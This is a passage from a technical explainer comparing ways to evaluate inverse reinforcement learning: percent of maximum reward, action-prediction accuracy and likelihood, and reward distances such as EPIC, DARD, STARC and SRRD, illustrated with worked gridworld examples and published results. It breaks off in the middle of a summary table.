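Schwarzer and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to gaps in the data. When the states with known rewards didn't cover every region that a policy might explore, the network sometimes inferred exploitable rewards with false local optima. If a false local optimum is the best plan under R̂, even an exact planner would choose it and could get a low score. If another plan has a higher return under R̂, an exact planner would choose that plan instead, and only trial-and-error training would get stuck. Using R̂ to score policies trained on the true reward would help distinguish these cases. If those policies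 get a higher return than the stuck policy, training failed to optimise R̂.

The usual remedy in imitation learning is to keep the new policy close to the demonstrations, but that would be useless here because the demonstrations are bad. Schwarzer and colleagues instead suggest keeping the policy close to states with known rewards, or collecting more rewards for the states it visits during training.

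### How hard should the planner optimise?

A deployed agent may optimise its reward less thoroughly than the evaluation planner and may do better as a result. For example, suppose the earlier grid with one bad cell now has 20 cells worth 10 and 175 worth 0, and the rewards of these 195 cells are all inferred correctly. The agent is Boltzmann-rational, with each inferred reward multiplied by β, so a higher β means stronger optimisation.

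| β | Expected true reward | Percent of maximum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (random choice) | 1.0 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 7.2 | 72% |
| 1 | 4.6 | 46% |
| 2 | −4.6 | −46% |
| Full optimisation | −10 | −100% |

Stronger optimisation first moves the agent from worthless cells to good ones, then mostly from the good cells to the bad one.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often optimising an imperfect reward more strongly ends up lowering the true return. They generated random environments and pairs of random rewards, treated one reward in each pair as the true one, and blended the two to get imperfect versions of it. They then optimised each imperfect reward at increasing strengths. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. They used value iteration throughout, so planner failure doesn't explain the drop. However, these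 errors were randomly generated, and errors from an IRL method may behave differently.

Their explanation is geometric. Each policy is represented by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and every reward corresponds to a direction in which its return increases. If the directions for the true and inferred rewards are less than 90 degrees apart, a path that starts inside the solid and follows the inferred direction also raises the true return. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and continue along the surface, which may lower the true return. Each further face forces another turn, with another risk of a drop.

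They also found that short-sighted agents suffer smaller drops, but the discount factor explained only about 1% of the variation.

If the deployed agent's planner is known and fixed, the evaluator should use that planner, because scoring with full optimisation could lead them to reject a reward that would work well in practice. But deployed planners often change. McKinney and colleagues give retraining with a more powerful algorithm as one reason for learning a reward at all, and a reward that scores 72% today could score −100% after the upgrade. Reporting the score at several planner strengths, including full optimisation, would reveal this.

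Weak optimisation is also hard to use as a safeguard, because finding the best β in the table requires knowing the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues offer a stopping rule that needs only an upper limit on the angle between the true and inferred rewards. It prevented the drop in every case they tested, but it stops optimisation as soon as the return under any reward within that angle might start to fall. This is usually too early for the true reward, and the average loss of true reward ranged from 10% to 44% across types of environment.

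## Does predicting the demonstrator's actions measure the same thing?

Researchers also judge inverse reinforcement learning by how well it predicts the demonstrator's actions. These predictions depend on both the inferred reward and the demonstrator model, while percent of maximum reward depends only on the inferred reward, because the evaluator plans with an optimal planner. The two tests can give opposite results. When Shah and colleagues ran both on an optimal demonstrator, the method that predicted actions best earned 2.6% of the maximum reward, and the method that predicted them worst earned 98.1%.

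### How to measure prediction

The simplest measure is the share of actions that a method predicts correctly. Arora and Doshi describe a version called *learned behaviour accuracy*, the percentage of demonstrated actions that match the actions of the policy for the inferred reward. Ratia and colleagues instead compare the *greedy policies* of the expert and the learner, which always take the action with the highest value. They measure the fraction of all states where the two policies agree, including states that the expert never visits.

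Suppose an optimal demonstrator in the corridor starts on square 2 and acts for ten steps, moving right three times and then staying on square 5. The true reward is (1, 0, 0, 0, 3), but an IRL method infers (2.5, 0, 0, 0, 3). The optimal plan for the inferred reward chooses the wrong action on squares 1 and 2, so the greedy policies agree on 60% of squares. The plan differs from the demonstrator on only the first of the ten demonstrated actions, so learned behaviour accuracy is 90%. Starting from square 2, the plan earns 41% of the maximum reward.

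*Likelihood* is the probability that a model assigns to the demonstrator's actions. Evaluators usually add up logarithms:

log L = Σ log P(aᵢ | sᵢ), with P(a | s) proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/η)

Under the inferred reward, Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a and then acting optimally. A higher η means a noisier demonstrator. Ratia and colleagues use this formula to fit the reward. To use it as a test, an evaluator applies it to demonstrations that the method did not see during inference.

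In the three-option example with η = 1, a demonstrator picks A with probability 98% under R1 and 27% under R2. The probability is also 98% under the true reward, because R1 only swaps the values of B and C, so the likelihood of this choice doesn't reveal R1's error either. Likelihood also depends on the scale of the reward. Dividing R2 by 100 raises the probability of A from 27% to 35%, although planning with it still leads to B and a score of 60%.

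### The best predictor had a useless reward

Shah and colleagues moved the walls but kept the rewards, then had each method predict the demonstrator's actions by combining its inferred reward with its own model of the demonstrator. These are the results for the optimal demonstrator. "Initialised" means the network first learned to imitate simulated optimal agents.

| Method | Actions predicted | Percent of maximum reward |
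| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint training, not initialised | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Joint training, initialised (Algorithm 2) | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Alternating training, not initialised | 63.0% | −4.2% |
| Alternating training, initialised | 62.8% | 86.2% |
| Algorithm 1 | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Assume optimal | 61.3% | 87.3% |
| Assume Boltzmann | 59.8% | 73.9% |
| Exact model of an optimal planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |

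For all twelve demonstrators, joint training without initialisation predicted actions best and the exact model predicted them worst. Accuracy and percent of maximum reward agree better if we leave out the exact model and the two methods without initialisation. Algorithm 2 then comes first on both measures and the Boltzmann assumption last, but across these five methods accuracy varies by less than 4 points, while percent of maximum reward varies by almost 15.

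Accuracy also barely drops when the optimality assumption fails on the Boltzmann demonstrator. It goes from 61.3% to 56.7%, while the score drops to 8.5%.

It is odd that all twelve demonstrators have the same 2.6%, with the same margin of 3.7 points, when accuracy ranges from 62.4% to 72.8%. Perhaps the rewards barely changed from their starting values and the network learned all the differences between demonstrators. But then it is hard to see how the network could predict 72.4% of actions after the walls moved, since it would need a rough estimate of where the rewards were. Shah and colleagues don't explain the repeated figure, which may be a reporting error.

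The conclusion doesn't depend on that column. Alternating training without initialisation scores between −8.7% and −0.8%, depending on the demonstrator, but it still predicts the optimal demonstrator slightly better than Algorithm 1 does.

### Why did the exact model predict so badly?

Shah and colleagues give only one reason for low accuracy, which is that several actions are often equally good. On an open 14 × 14 grid with one goal, where every move succeeds, 169 of the 196 squares are in neither the goal's row nor its column. Each of these has two equally good first moves. If the demonstrator chooses between them at random, even a perfect model of the demonstrator can predict only 57% of its actions. Percent of maximum reward is unaffected, because either move earns the maximum.

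Ties between equally good actions could also give the networks an advantage. If the demonstrator breaks ties consistently, such as by always moving up before right, a network trained on its behaviour can learn that pattern, but an exact planner can't. However, if ties were the only problem, an exact planner would still score well above 25.7%, which is not much better than the 20% expected from guessing among five actions.

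The rest of the explanation is conjecture. The exact model assigns a probability to every action, and these probabilities can be nearly equal even when the model ranks the actions correctly. If the best action has a value of 3.3 and the other four have values of 3.25, a Boltzmann-rational model gives the best action a probability of only 21%, but an optimal planner always picks it. Shah told Filan that he had once worked out weights that made the network plan optimally, but the values of the best and second-best actions were about as close as 3.3 and 3.25. With those weights, the network would have picked the right actions and still done badly on the loss function, which measures how well it fits the demonstrator's behaviour. Nearly equal probabilities may also have affected the exact model's accuracy, depending on how Shah and colleagues turned them into predictions.

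The change of grids may also have contributed to the gap. The 98.1% comes from the grids used for inference, and the 25.7% comes from grids with new walls, where previously harmless errors in the reward map could change the predicted route. Scoring the inferred rewards on the new grids would show how much of the gap is due to the change of grids.

### Wrong rewards that predict perfectly

With a wrong model of the demonstrator, a wrong reward can still predict the demonstrator's actions, as in the earlier example of a demonstrator who picks A. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't rule out any reward. They treat a planner p as a function that turns a reward R into a policy p(R). For any policy π and any reward R, some planner satisfies p(R) = π, because p can be the planner that returns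 π for every reward.

In a less artificial case, the demonstrator minimises −R* and so acts just like one who maximises R*. The same reversal works for any planner p. If −p is the planner that applies p to the negated reward, so that −p(R) = p(−R), then −p(−R*) = p(R*).

We can apply these constructions to the myopic demonstrator in the corridor, which sees only two moves ahead and steps left from square 2. Every pair in this table predicts all of its actions:

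| Demonstrator model | Inferred reward | Actions predicted | Score from square 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Myopic maximiser | True reward | 100% | 100% |
| Myopic minimiser | True reward with signs reversed | 100% | 0% |
| Ignores the reward | Zero everywhere | 100% | 0% to 100%, depending on ties |
| Maximises the next reward only | 1 for each demonstrated action, 0 for others | 100% | 41% |
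| Minimises the next reward only | −1 for each demonstrated action, 0 for others | 100% | 0% |

The 41% is the demonstrator's own return as a share of the maximum, because an optimal planner for that reward copies the demonstrator exactly. The reward in the last row makes the planner avoid everything the demonstrator does, so the planner moves between squares 2 and 3 or stays on one of them, and never collects anything.

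Testing in new environments rules out some of these planner-reward pairs, but not all. A planner that ignores the reward and repeats a memorised policy will fail when the walls move. But a planner that minimises the reversed reward will still predict every action, because it behaves like the true demonstrator in every environment. Shah and colleagues note that, for this reason, assuming the demonstrator plans the same way everywhere doesn't solve the problem.

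However, their networks probably didn't learn this particular reversal. If half of the ten runs had found the true rewards and half their opposites, the average could also be close to zero, but the results would vary between runs far more than a margin of 3.7 points suggests.

Preferring simple explanations doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the planner and the reward. Any pair that explains the behaviour must contain enough information to generate the policy. The pairs in the last three rows of the table contain little more than that, so they are among the simplest. The reversed pair takes only slightly more code than the true one. These results assume a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code.

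They also argue, without a proof, that the true pair for a person is much more complex than these artificial ones. That pair would have to specify, for example, why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

The possible loss is large. Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues that for any policy, there is a reward under which its regret is at least half of the worst possible regret. Suppose an agent chooses between two options, each with a reward between −1 and 1. If it picks one for certain, its regret could be 2, because that option might be worth −1 and the other 1. Choosing at random limits its expected regret to 1, and no other policy has a lower limit.

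This result shows that a method needs assumptions about the demonstrator that observation can't supply, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*. It doesn't rule out reward inference in practice. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) considers an optimistic scenario in which only a few of these assumptions are needed and people can provide them by labelling examples.

Initialising the network to plan optimally is one such assumption. With joint training, it raised the percent of maximum reward for the optimal demonstrator from 2.6% to 88.5%, but lowered accuracy in predicting the demonstrator's actions from 72.4% to 63.6%. A researcher who chose between the two versions by accuracy would have dropped this assumption and ended up with much less useful inferred rewards.

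### A few actions can cost most of the return

Prediction accuracy usually gives every mistake the same weight, but some mistakes can reduce reward much more than others. Suppose two policies in the corridor each differ from the optimal one on a single square, so each agrees with it on 80% of squares. The first policy's mistake is on square 1, which an agent that starts on square 2 never visits, so the agent still scores 100%. The second policy's mistake is to stay put on square 3, so the agent never reaches square 5 and scores 0%.

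Ratia and colleagues designed their narrow-passage task with this kind of risk in mind. One corner of the grid has a slightly better reward than the other squares, and the agent must walk along a passage beside a pit to reach it. The expert's return was 0.996. All three IRL methods returned more than 0.95, and the best returned 0.987. Ratia and colleagues attribute the weaker results mainly to solutions in which the agent fell into the pit from some squares or took too long to get out. The average loss was small, so the task is a better example of how a local mistake can matter than of a large disagreement between the measures.

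In the sailing task, policy match and return gave very different results. Two methods each matched the expert's policy in 93.91% of states, but one had a return of −11.76, the same as the expert's, and the other had a return of −416.44. Of two versions of another method, the one that matched more states had the lower return. It matched 86.29% of states and had a return of −16,814, while the other matched 85.43% and had a return of −395.

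Most of the lost return came from a few moves into the wind. Each such move lowers the return by 100,000, so if we ignore discounting, one such move in about every 250 trips would explain the gap between −11.76 and −416.44. The method that matched the expert's return did so despite choosing a different action in about 6% of states.

Counting only demonstrated actions, or weighting states by how often the expert visits them, reduces the influence of irrelevant states, but neither accounts for how much each mistake reduces the return. In the corridor example, the single wrong action out of ten reduced the return by 59%. Weighting each mistake by the return it loses would fix this, but calculating that loss requires the true reward.

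### When prediction is the better test

Unlike percent of maximum reward, prediction is something an evaluator can measure on recordings of real people, whose true reward is unknown.

Prediction accuracy is also the right measure when the aim is to forecast behaviour. Arora and Doshi list the application of getting past a perimeter patrol by learning the patrollers' preferences and route. The intruder needs to know where the patrollers will go, including when they make mistakes.

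A wrong reward can even give better forecasts than the true one. Suppose the intruder knows the myopic robot's true reward, (1, 0, 0, 0, 3), but assumes the robot plans optimally. The intruder then predicts that the robot will walk right from square 2, when it actually steps left. With the wrong reward (2.5, 0, 0, 0, 3) and the same assumption, the intruder predicts correctly on every square.

That success may not last if the environment changes. If someone adds an empty square before the last one, the myopic robot can no longer see the right end from square 3, so it turns left. Walking right still scores higher under the wrong reward, at 24.3 compared with 22.5, so the prediction for that square is now wrong. Testing predictions in changed environments can expose errors that cancelled out in the original one, and it doesn't require the true reward. But it can't rule out a model that treats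 the robot as minimising a reversed reward, because that model would predict the robot's actions correctly in both corridors.

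## How does the score compare with direct distances between reward functions?

A *reward distance* compares two reward functions directly, without running the policy that either one produces. Raw L2 distance is poorly suited to this because it changes with scaling and shaping. In 2020, Gleave and colleagues proposed Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which is unaffected by either and doesn't depend on a planner or on a single test environment. A distance measures errors throughout the reward function, whereas percent of maximum reward reflects only those that change the plan, so the two can give very different results for the same inferred reward.

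### How EPIC works

EPIC removes any potential shaping from both rewards and then measures how closely they are correlated. The removal step, *canonicalisation*, replaces each reward with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The lower-case letters stand for one particular transition, and the capitals are random variables. The evaluator draws S and S′ independently from a distribution over states, and A from a distribution over actions. If shaping lowers the reward for this transition by Φ(s), it also lowers the average reward for leaving s by Φ(s), so subtracting that average cancels the change. The average reward for leaving s′ cancels γΦ(s′) in the same way, and the last term removes the remaining constant.

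In the corridor, the shaped reward from earlier gives 7 for moving from square 2 to square 3 and −2 for staying on square 5. The true reward gives 0 for the move and 3 for staying. If all squares are equally likely, canonicalising either reward gives −0.8 for the move and 2.2 for staying. For the move under the shaped reward, the calculation is 7 − 1.98 − 7.8 + 1.98 = −0.8.

The second step is the *Pearson distance*,

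D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

where ρ is the correlation between the two canonicalised rewards. The evaluator calculates it over transitions drawn from a *coverage distribution*, which says how much each transition counts. Correlation ignores scale, so multiplying a reward by a positive constant has no effect. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 1 for exact opposites and about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones.

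### R1 and R2 change places

The choice among A, B and C needs only the Pearson step, because all three options start in the same state and end the task. With the options weighted equally, R1 is 0.76 from the true reward, slightly farther than an uncorrelated reward would be, and R2 is 0.12 from it. Percent of maximum reward ranks them in the opposite order, giving R1 100% and R2 60%.

The score correctly reflects what an agent will do while all three options are open, but the distance captures how well each function matches the true rewards as a whole. R1 puts C 16 points above B, when it should be 16 below. R2 misorders only A and B, whose true rewards differ by just 4 points. If A closes, an agent following R2 will choose B, the better remaining option, while one following R1 will choose C.

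However, equal weights are a choice, and a different coverage distribution can reverse the result:

| Weights on A, B and C | Distance of R1 | Distance of R2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One third each | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| 49.5%, 49.5%, 1% | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 0 | 1 |

If the coverage distribution gives C no weight, R1 looks perfect and R2 looks like the exact opposite of the true reward. The choice of coverage distribution therefore matters as much for a distance as the choice of test environments does for a score.

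A small change in the inferred reward can also make the score jump, while a distance changes gradually. Suppose each square of the corridor has equal weight as a destination. The inferred reward (2, 0, 0, 0, 3) is at a distance of 0.16 from the true reward, and (2.5, 0, 0, 0, 3) is slightly further away, at 0.23. An agent that starts on square 2 scores 100% with the first inferred reward and 41% with the second.

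An inferred reward can be close to the true reward and still get the worst possible score. In the grid with 20 good cells, 175 worthless ones and one bad cell inferred as the best, the inferred reward is 0.25 from the true reward, far closer than R1, but it scores −100%.

### Does a low distance predict a good plan?

The EPIC regret bound from earlier applies under any dynamics, including those of untested environments, as long as the coverage distribution includes the transitions that the two optimal plans make there. A score from one environment doesn't provide such a guarantee for others. But the bound can be very loose, so experiments are needed to determine whether realistic distances are informative.

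Gleave and colleagues calculated distances from data collected in the original version of the maze described earlier, then trained policies in a version with the wall moved. Policies from the original maze run straight into the new wall. They tried three coverage distributions, based on random actions, an expert's actions and a mixture of the two:

| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | True return, wall moved |
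| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −6.30 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, action-dependent | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −29.1 |

Under all three distributions, EPIC separates the two learned rewards that led to good policies from the two that didn't. It doesn't rank the two good rewards correctly, but the training may explain this, since both led to better policies than the true reward did in this maze. The sample is small, with only four learned rewards in one task.

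The method can fail on a reward like Mirage, which is wrong only near one distant spot. Random agents rarely reach that spot and the expert has no reason to, so data from either gives Mirage a lower distance than any learned reward. The mixture includes agents that get past the wall and then wander, which raises the distance to 0.397. That is still slightly lower than the distance for state-only AIRL, even though the state-only AIRL policies did better. Gleave and colleagues note that no black-box test, including one that runs policies, can detect errors on transitions it never visits.

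EPIC can also detect a false positive that scoring the plan would miss. Gleave and colleagues compare two rewards on a 3 × 3 grid, one of which has a penalty of 4 for falling off a cliff. If every move succeeds, the two rewards have the same optimal policy. If the agent can slip, the optimal policy for the cliff reward takes a safer row, despite a penalty of 1. The EPIC distance between the rewards is 0.27, and computing it doesn't require knowing whether the agent can slip.

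*Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (Adeniji, Xie and Abbeel, 2022) uses EPIC distance in place of test runs to choose among many skills a robot arm has already learned, each with its own learned reward. For a new task, the method searches for the skill whose reward has the lowest EPIC distance from the task's reward. On a block-pushing task, the skill it found earned 80.2 without further training, compared with 75.4 for a similar search that ran each candidate skill. On a light-switch task, the EPIC search did worse, earning 182 compared with 208. These averages come from three random seeds, so they mainly suggest that EPIC can find a reasonable candidate without test runs.

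### Rewards for impossible moves

EPIC canonicalises a reward by averaging over pairs of states drawn independently, so in the corridor it includes jumps from square 1 to square 5. This is deliberate, because a jump that is impossible now might be possible under other dynamics. But a neural network that learned a reward from real behaviour was not trained on such jumps, so its output for them may be meaningless.

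Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, avoid most of these jumps with the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD). It replaces the canonicalisation step with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

Here S′ is a state that can follow s, and S″ is a state that can follow s′, both drawn from a model of the dynamics. The last term can still pair states that don't follow each other, but those states are usually close together. The Pearson step is the same as in EPIC.

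Wulfe and colleagues compared the two distances in a task where an agent avoids bouncing balls and in one where a robot arm reaches for a target. These are the results for learned rewards, with coverage from random actions:

| Task | Reward learned from | EPIC | DARD | True return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bouncing balls | Reward labels | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing balls | Preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |
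| Reaching arm | Reward labels | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Reaching arm | Preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

EPIC gives both bouncing-balls rewards distances close to that of an uncorrelated reward, although both rewards led to good policies. For the arm, it ranks the two rewards in the wrong order. DARD ranks the rewards correctly in both tasks, but the size of its distances doesn't reliably indicate how much return is lost. Its distance almost quadruples for a 10% drop in return with the bouncing balls, but rises by only about a quarter for a 60% drop with the arm.

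The bouncing-balls comparison also puts EPIC at somewhat of a disadvantage, since Wulfe and colleagues chose the network's inputs so that impossible transitions would cause problems. DARD, however, mostly compares noise when neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward, as they do for a robot with short time steps and a smooth reward.

Neither distance measures how easy a reward is to learn from. Both distances are 0 between the true bouncing-balls reward and a shaped version of it, yet training on the shaped version gave a true return of 12.0, compared with 9.6 for training on the true reward.

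### STARC

A distance designed for one known environment can ignore more than scaling and shaping. Suppose a move reaches its intended square 80% of the time and slips sideways otherwise. Paying 1 for the intended square and 0 for a slip averages 0.8 per move. So does paying 0.5 for the intended square and 2 for a slip. Changing a reward in this way is *S′-redistribution*. Formally, R₁ and R₂ differ by S′-redistribution if, for every state s and action a,

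E[R₁(s, a, S′)] = E[R₂(s, a, S′)]

where S′ follows the environment's dynamics. Transitions with zero probability don't affect these averages, so their rewards can be anything.

Under fixed dynamics, two rewards rank all policies identically if and only if they differ by some combination of potential shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution. Skalse and colleagues therefore built a family of distances, Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC), that ignore all three and nothing else. A STARC distance takes three steps:

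1. Canonicalise both rewards, so that shaping and S′-redistribution make no difference.
2. Divide each result by its size, as measured by some norm, so that scale makes no difference. An all-zero result stays as it is.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

One way to canonicalise is to choose any fixed policy π and calculate

C(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(S′)]

This is how much more return the agent gets by taking action a once and then following π than by following π from the start. In the corridor, if π always stays put, stepping from square 4 to square 5 has a canonical value of 30, stepping from 2 to 1 has a value of 10, and staying anywhere has a value of 0. The shaped corridor reward gives the same values. If π is instead an optimal demonstrator's policy, the canonical values are the negatives of the losses L(s, a) in the feasible-set formula, so the distance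 compares those losses after rescaling.

### What a STARC distance guarantees

STARC distances track *worst-case regret*, the largest loss of true return from any policy change that doesn't lower return under the inferred reward. This is broader than the regret used in percent of maximum reward.

In the three-option example, choosing A 80% of the time and B otherwise has a return of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 under R1, the same as always choosing C. Switching to C therefore doesn't lower the return under R1, but it lowers the true return from 9.2 to −10, a loss of 19.2, or 96% of the range between the best and worst policies. For R2, the worst switch that doesn't lower its return is from always choosing A to choosing B with probability 18/19 and C otherwise, which lowers the true return by 4.8, or 24% of the range.

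If the first two steps use a uniformly random policy and the L2 norm, the STARC distance in this example is twice the Pearson distance. That gives 1.51 for R1 and 0.24 for R2, so the distances rank the rewards in the same order as worst-case regret.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the two always stay within constant factors of each other. Let range stand for the best true return minus the worst. The upper bound says that for any two policies π₁ and π₂ with J(π₂; R̂) ≥ J(π₁; R̂),

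J(π₁; R*) − J(π₂; R*) ≤ U × range × STARC distance

The lower bound says that at least one such pair satisfies

J(π₁; R*) − J(π₂; R*) ≥ L × range × STARC distance

U and L are positive constants that don't depend on the two rewards. A low distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. Any other distance with both properties must agree with the STARC distances up to constant factors.

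Skalse and colleagues criticise EPIC for lacking both of these bounds. Its regret bound is proportional to the size of the true reward, ‖R*‖₂, which can be very large even when the best policy is only slightly better than the worst. For example, shaping the true reward with huge potentials increases ‖R*‖₂ without changing how any two policies compare. EPIC also has no lower bound, because two rewards can rank policies identically in every environment and still have a positive EPIC distance. DARD has no proven regret bound, and its last term lets rewards for impossible transitions affect the result.

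They also tested how well 223 measures tracked regret in small random environments with 32 states and four actions, using 49,152 pairs of rewards. The test considered only optimal policies, so it comes close to testing how well each distance predicts a range-normalised score. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance that used the same norm. With the L1 norm, which adds up absolute values, STARC's correlation rose to 0.873. Some other norms did much worse, and one combination based on EPIC's canonicalisation had a correlation of only 0.052.

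Even a correlation of 0.873 leaves about a quarter of the variation in regret unexplained. With 32 states, exact planning takes almost no time, so it is better to calculate the optimal plan's regret directly than to predict it from a distance. A distance is more useful when planning takes a lot of computation, but it is also harder to estimate then. In a continuous robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped version of it, although the correct distance is 0. The estimates still ranked four altered rewards in the expected order, from the shaped version as the closest to the negative of the true reward as the farthest, at 1.71.

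### Can any distance put a lower limit on regret?

Gleave and colleagues write that no reward distance can give a lower bound on regret in arbitrary environments. Their counterexample is the environment mentioned earlier, where the next state is random whatever the agent does, so regret is always zero.

This is consistent with STARC's lower bound, because a STARC distance depends on the dynamics. In the random environment, canonicalisation turns both rewards into zero everywhere, so the distance between them is zero and the bound holds. The same two rewards can be far apart in another environment. EPIC, by contrast, gives a pair of rewards the same distance under all dynamics.

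A drawback of STARC distances is that they compare rewards only under the dynamics used to compute them. In the original corridor, the shaped reward stored as a table of squares and actions has a STARC distance of 0 from the true reward, but it fails once the wall is in place. Recalculating the distance with the new dynamics would reveal the problem, but the evaluator has to know those dynamics. EPIC would have given this reward a positive distance from the start, because the table assigns the wrong reward to a blocked step.

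STARC's lower bound also applies only to worst-case regret. R1 is at a STARC distance of 1.51, yet its optimal plan has no regret and scores 100%. A high distance therefore shows that some change of policy that increases the inferred reward would be bad, though the optimal plan may still be good. This matters most if the agent might optimise only partly or lose access to its best option.

### Correlation of returns

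Some researchers compare two reward functions by scoring the same episodes with both and calculating the correlation between the returns. On a simulated hopping robot, one imitation-learning method recovers a reward whose episode returns have a correlation of 0.99 with the true returns, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for two other methods.

Rewards that correlate strongly with the true ones can still lead to the wrong choice, as R2's do with a correlation of 0.97. A modest correlation can also accompany good behaviour. On the video game Pong, the reward from the same imitation method has a correlation of only 0.67, yet the policy that the method learns averages 19 points, compared with the expert's 21. The method learns this policy along with the reward instead of planning for the finished reward, so the result isn't quite a percent of maximum reward.

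The result also depends heavily on which episodes the evaluator uses. When Gleave and colleagues turned the correlation into a Pearson distance and measured it on an expert's episodes, Mirage was less than 0.00001 from the true reward.

Shaping can also change the correlation if episodes start in different states. With a fixed start, it shifts all returns by the same amount (provided that episodes never end or always end in the same state), which leaves the correlation unchanged. With two possible starts, adding a huge potential to one of them under both rewards makes every return depend mostly on where the episode began, so the correlation approaches 1. If the potentials have opposite signs, it approaches −1. Gleave and colleagues found a correlation-based distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards in a simple task with random starts, while EPIC correctly gave almost 0.

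### Parameter error

If a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as a car's speed and its distance from other cars, the evaluator can compare the inferred weights with the true ones. The difference, called *parameter error*, is useful for studying the weights themselves, but like L2 distance, it is sensitive to scale and shaping. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of the weight vectors, which removes the effect of scale but not of shaping.

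A tiny error in the demonstrator model can also produce a very large parameter error. Suppose a demonstrator chooses between an option worth θ and one worth nothing, and takes the valuable option 99.9% of the time. An observer who assumes the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational infers that θ is log(0.999/0.001), or about 6.9. But suppose the demonstrator presses the wrong button once in every thousand choices, and the observer's model leaves this out. A demonstrator with a θ of 12 then behaves almost exactly like one with a θ of 100, and the observer infers about 6.9 for both.

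The observer's model of how this demonstrator chooses is off by only a tenth of a percentage point, but its error about θ is 5.1 when θ is 12 and 93.1 when θ is 100, and can be arbitrarily large. Percent of maximum reward is 100% in both cases, since the planner takes the valuable option. If someone adds a third option worth 10, a planner that relies on the inferred value takes it instead, scoring 83% in the first case and 10% in the second. The original score was correct for the original options, but the parameter error indicated that the planner could choose badly when the options changed.

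### Comparing rewards with few samples

EPIC and DARD can both give wrong results if the evaluator knows the rewards for only a few transitions. A 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions between states, but an agent that moves one square at a time in four directions can make fewer than 400 of them. EPIC's averages also include all the others. When those are missing, the standard estimate still divides by the full number of transitions, so some shaping stays in the result.

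*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) illustrates the effect of missing transitions on EPIC with eight states and randomly shaped versions of a constant reward. When every transition is available, EPIC gives all versions the same canonical value. When about a third of the transitions are missing, the values have a standard deviation of 2.84, which rises to 7.36 when 77% are missing.

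Their alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), bases its averages on transitions that are more likely to be in the data:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)]

S₁ contains the states that follow s′, and S₂ contains those that follow s. S₃ contains the starting states of all sampled transitions, and S₄ contains the states that follow them. S₅ and S₆ contain the states that follow those in S₁ and S₂, respectively. The first three averages serve the same purpose as EPIC's but don't cancel all the potentials, and the last four cancel the rest. SRRD then uses the Pearson distance.

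Nyanhongo and colleagues prove upper limits on how much shaping can remain, relative to the size of the rewards. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward, the limit is M/Z for EPIC, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/(3Z) for SRRD. The proof assumes that hardly any data are missing for transitions that follow the dynamics. Because these are upper limits, SRRD doesn't necessarily have the smallest error in a given case.

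Tests on 20 × 20 grids compared a sampled reward with a shaped version of it. The distance between the two should be 0, and SRRD approached 0 with fewer samples than EPIC or DARD. When agents could move only to neighbouring squares, EPIC did hardly better than a Pearson distance without canonicalisation.

Nyanhongo and colleagues also used the distances to identify which agent had produced a given reward, by finding the most similar rewards among labelled examples. They tested this in seven settings, including StarCraft II and hospital records, with four kinds of reward in each. SRRD had the highest accuracy in 23 of the 28 combinations of setting and reward type. Its lead was often small for rewards inferred by IRL, such as 63.3% compared with 60.7% for EPIC on the hospital records with AIRL. Identifying agents is a different task from predicting regret, so these results don't show that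 a low SRRD distance means a good plan. However, they also prove that the difference in performance disappears as the distance approaches 0.

The SRRD paper leaves STARC out of these comparisons on the grounds that STARC has to calculate the value of a policy. That can take about as much computation as planning, which direct distances are meant to avoid. The objection is strongest for large tasks. In a small grid the calculation takes little computation, and a comparison there would have shown what SRRD loses by avoiding it.

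### What each approach needs

All of these methods compare an inferred reward with the true one, so they all need some access to the true reward. They differ in what else the evaluator has to supply:

| Approach | True reward | Coverage distribution | Dynamics | Planner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Percent of maximum reward | Needed to plan and to score | None, but start states matter | Needed, or a simulator | Needed |
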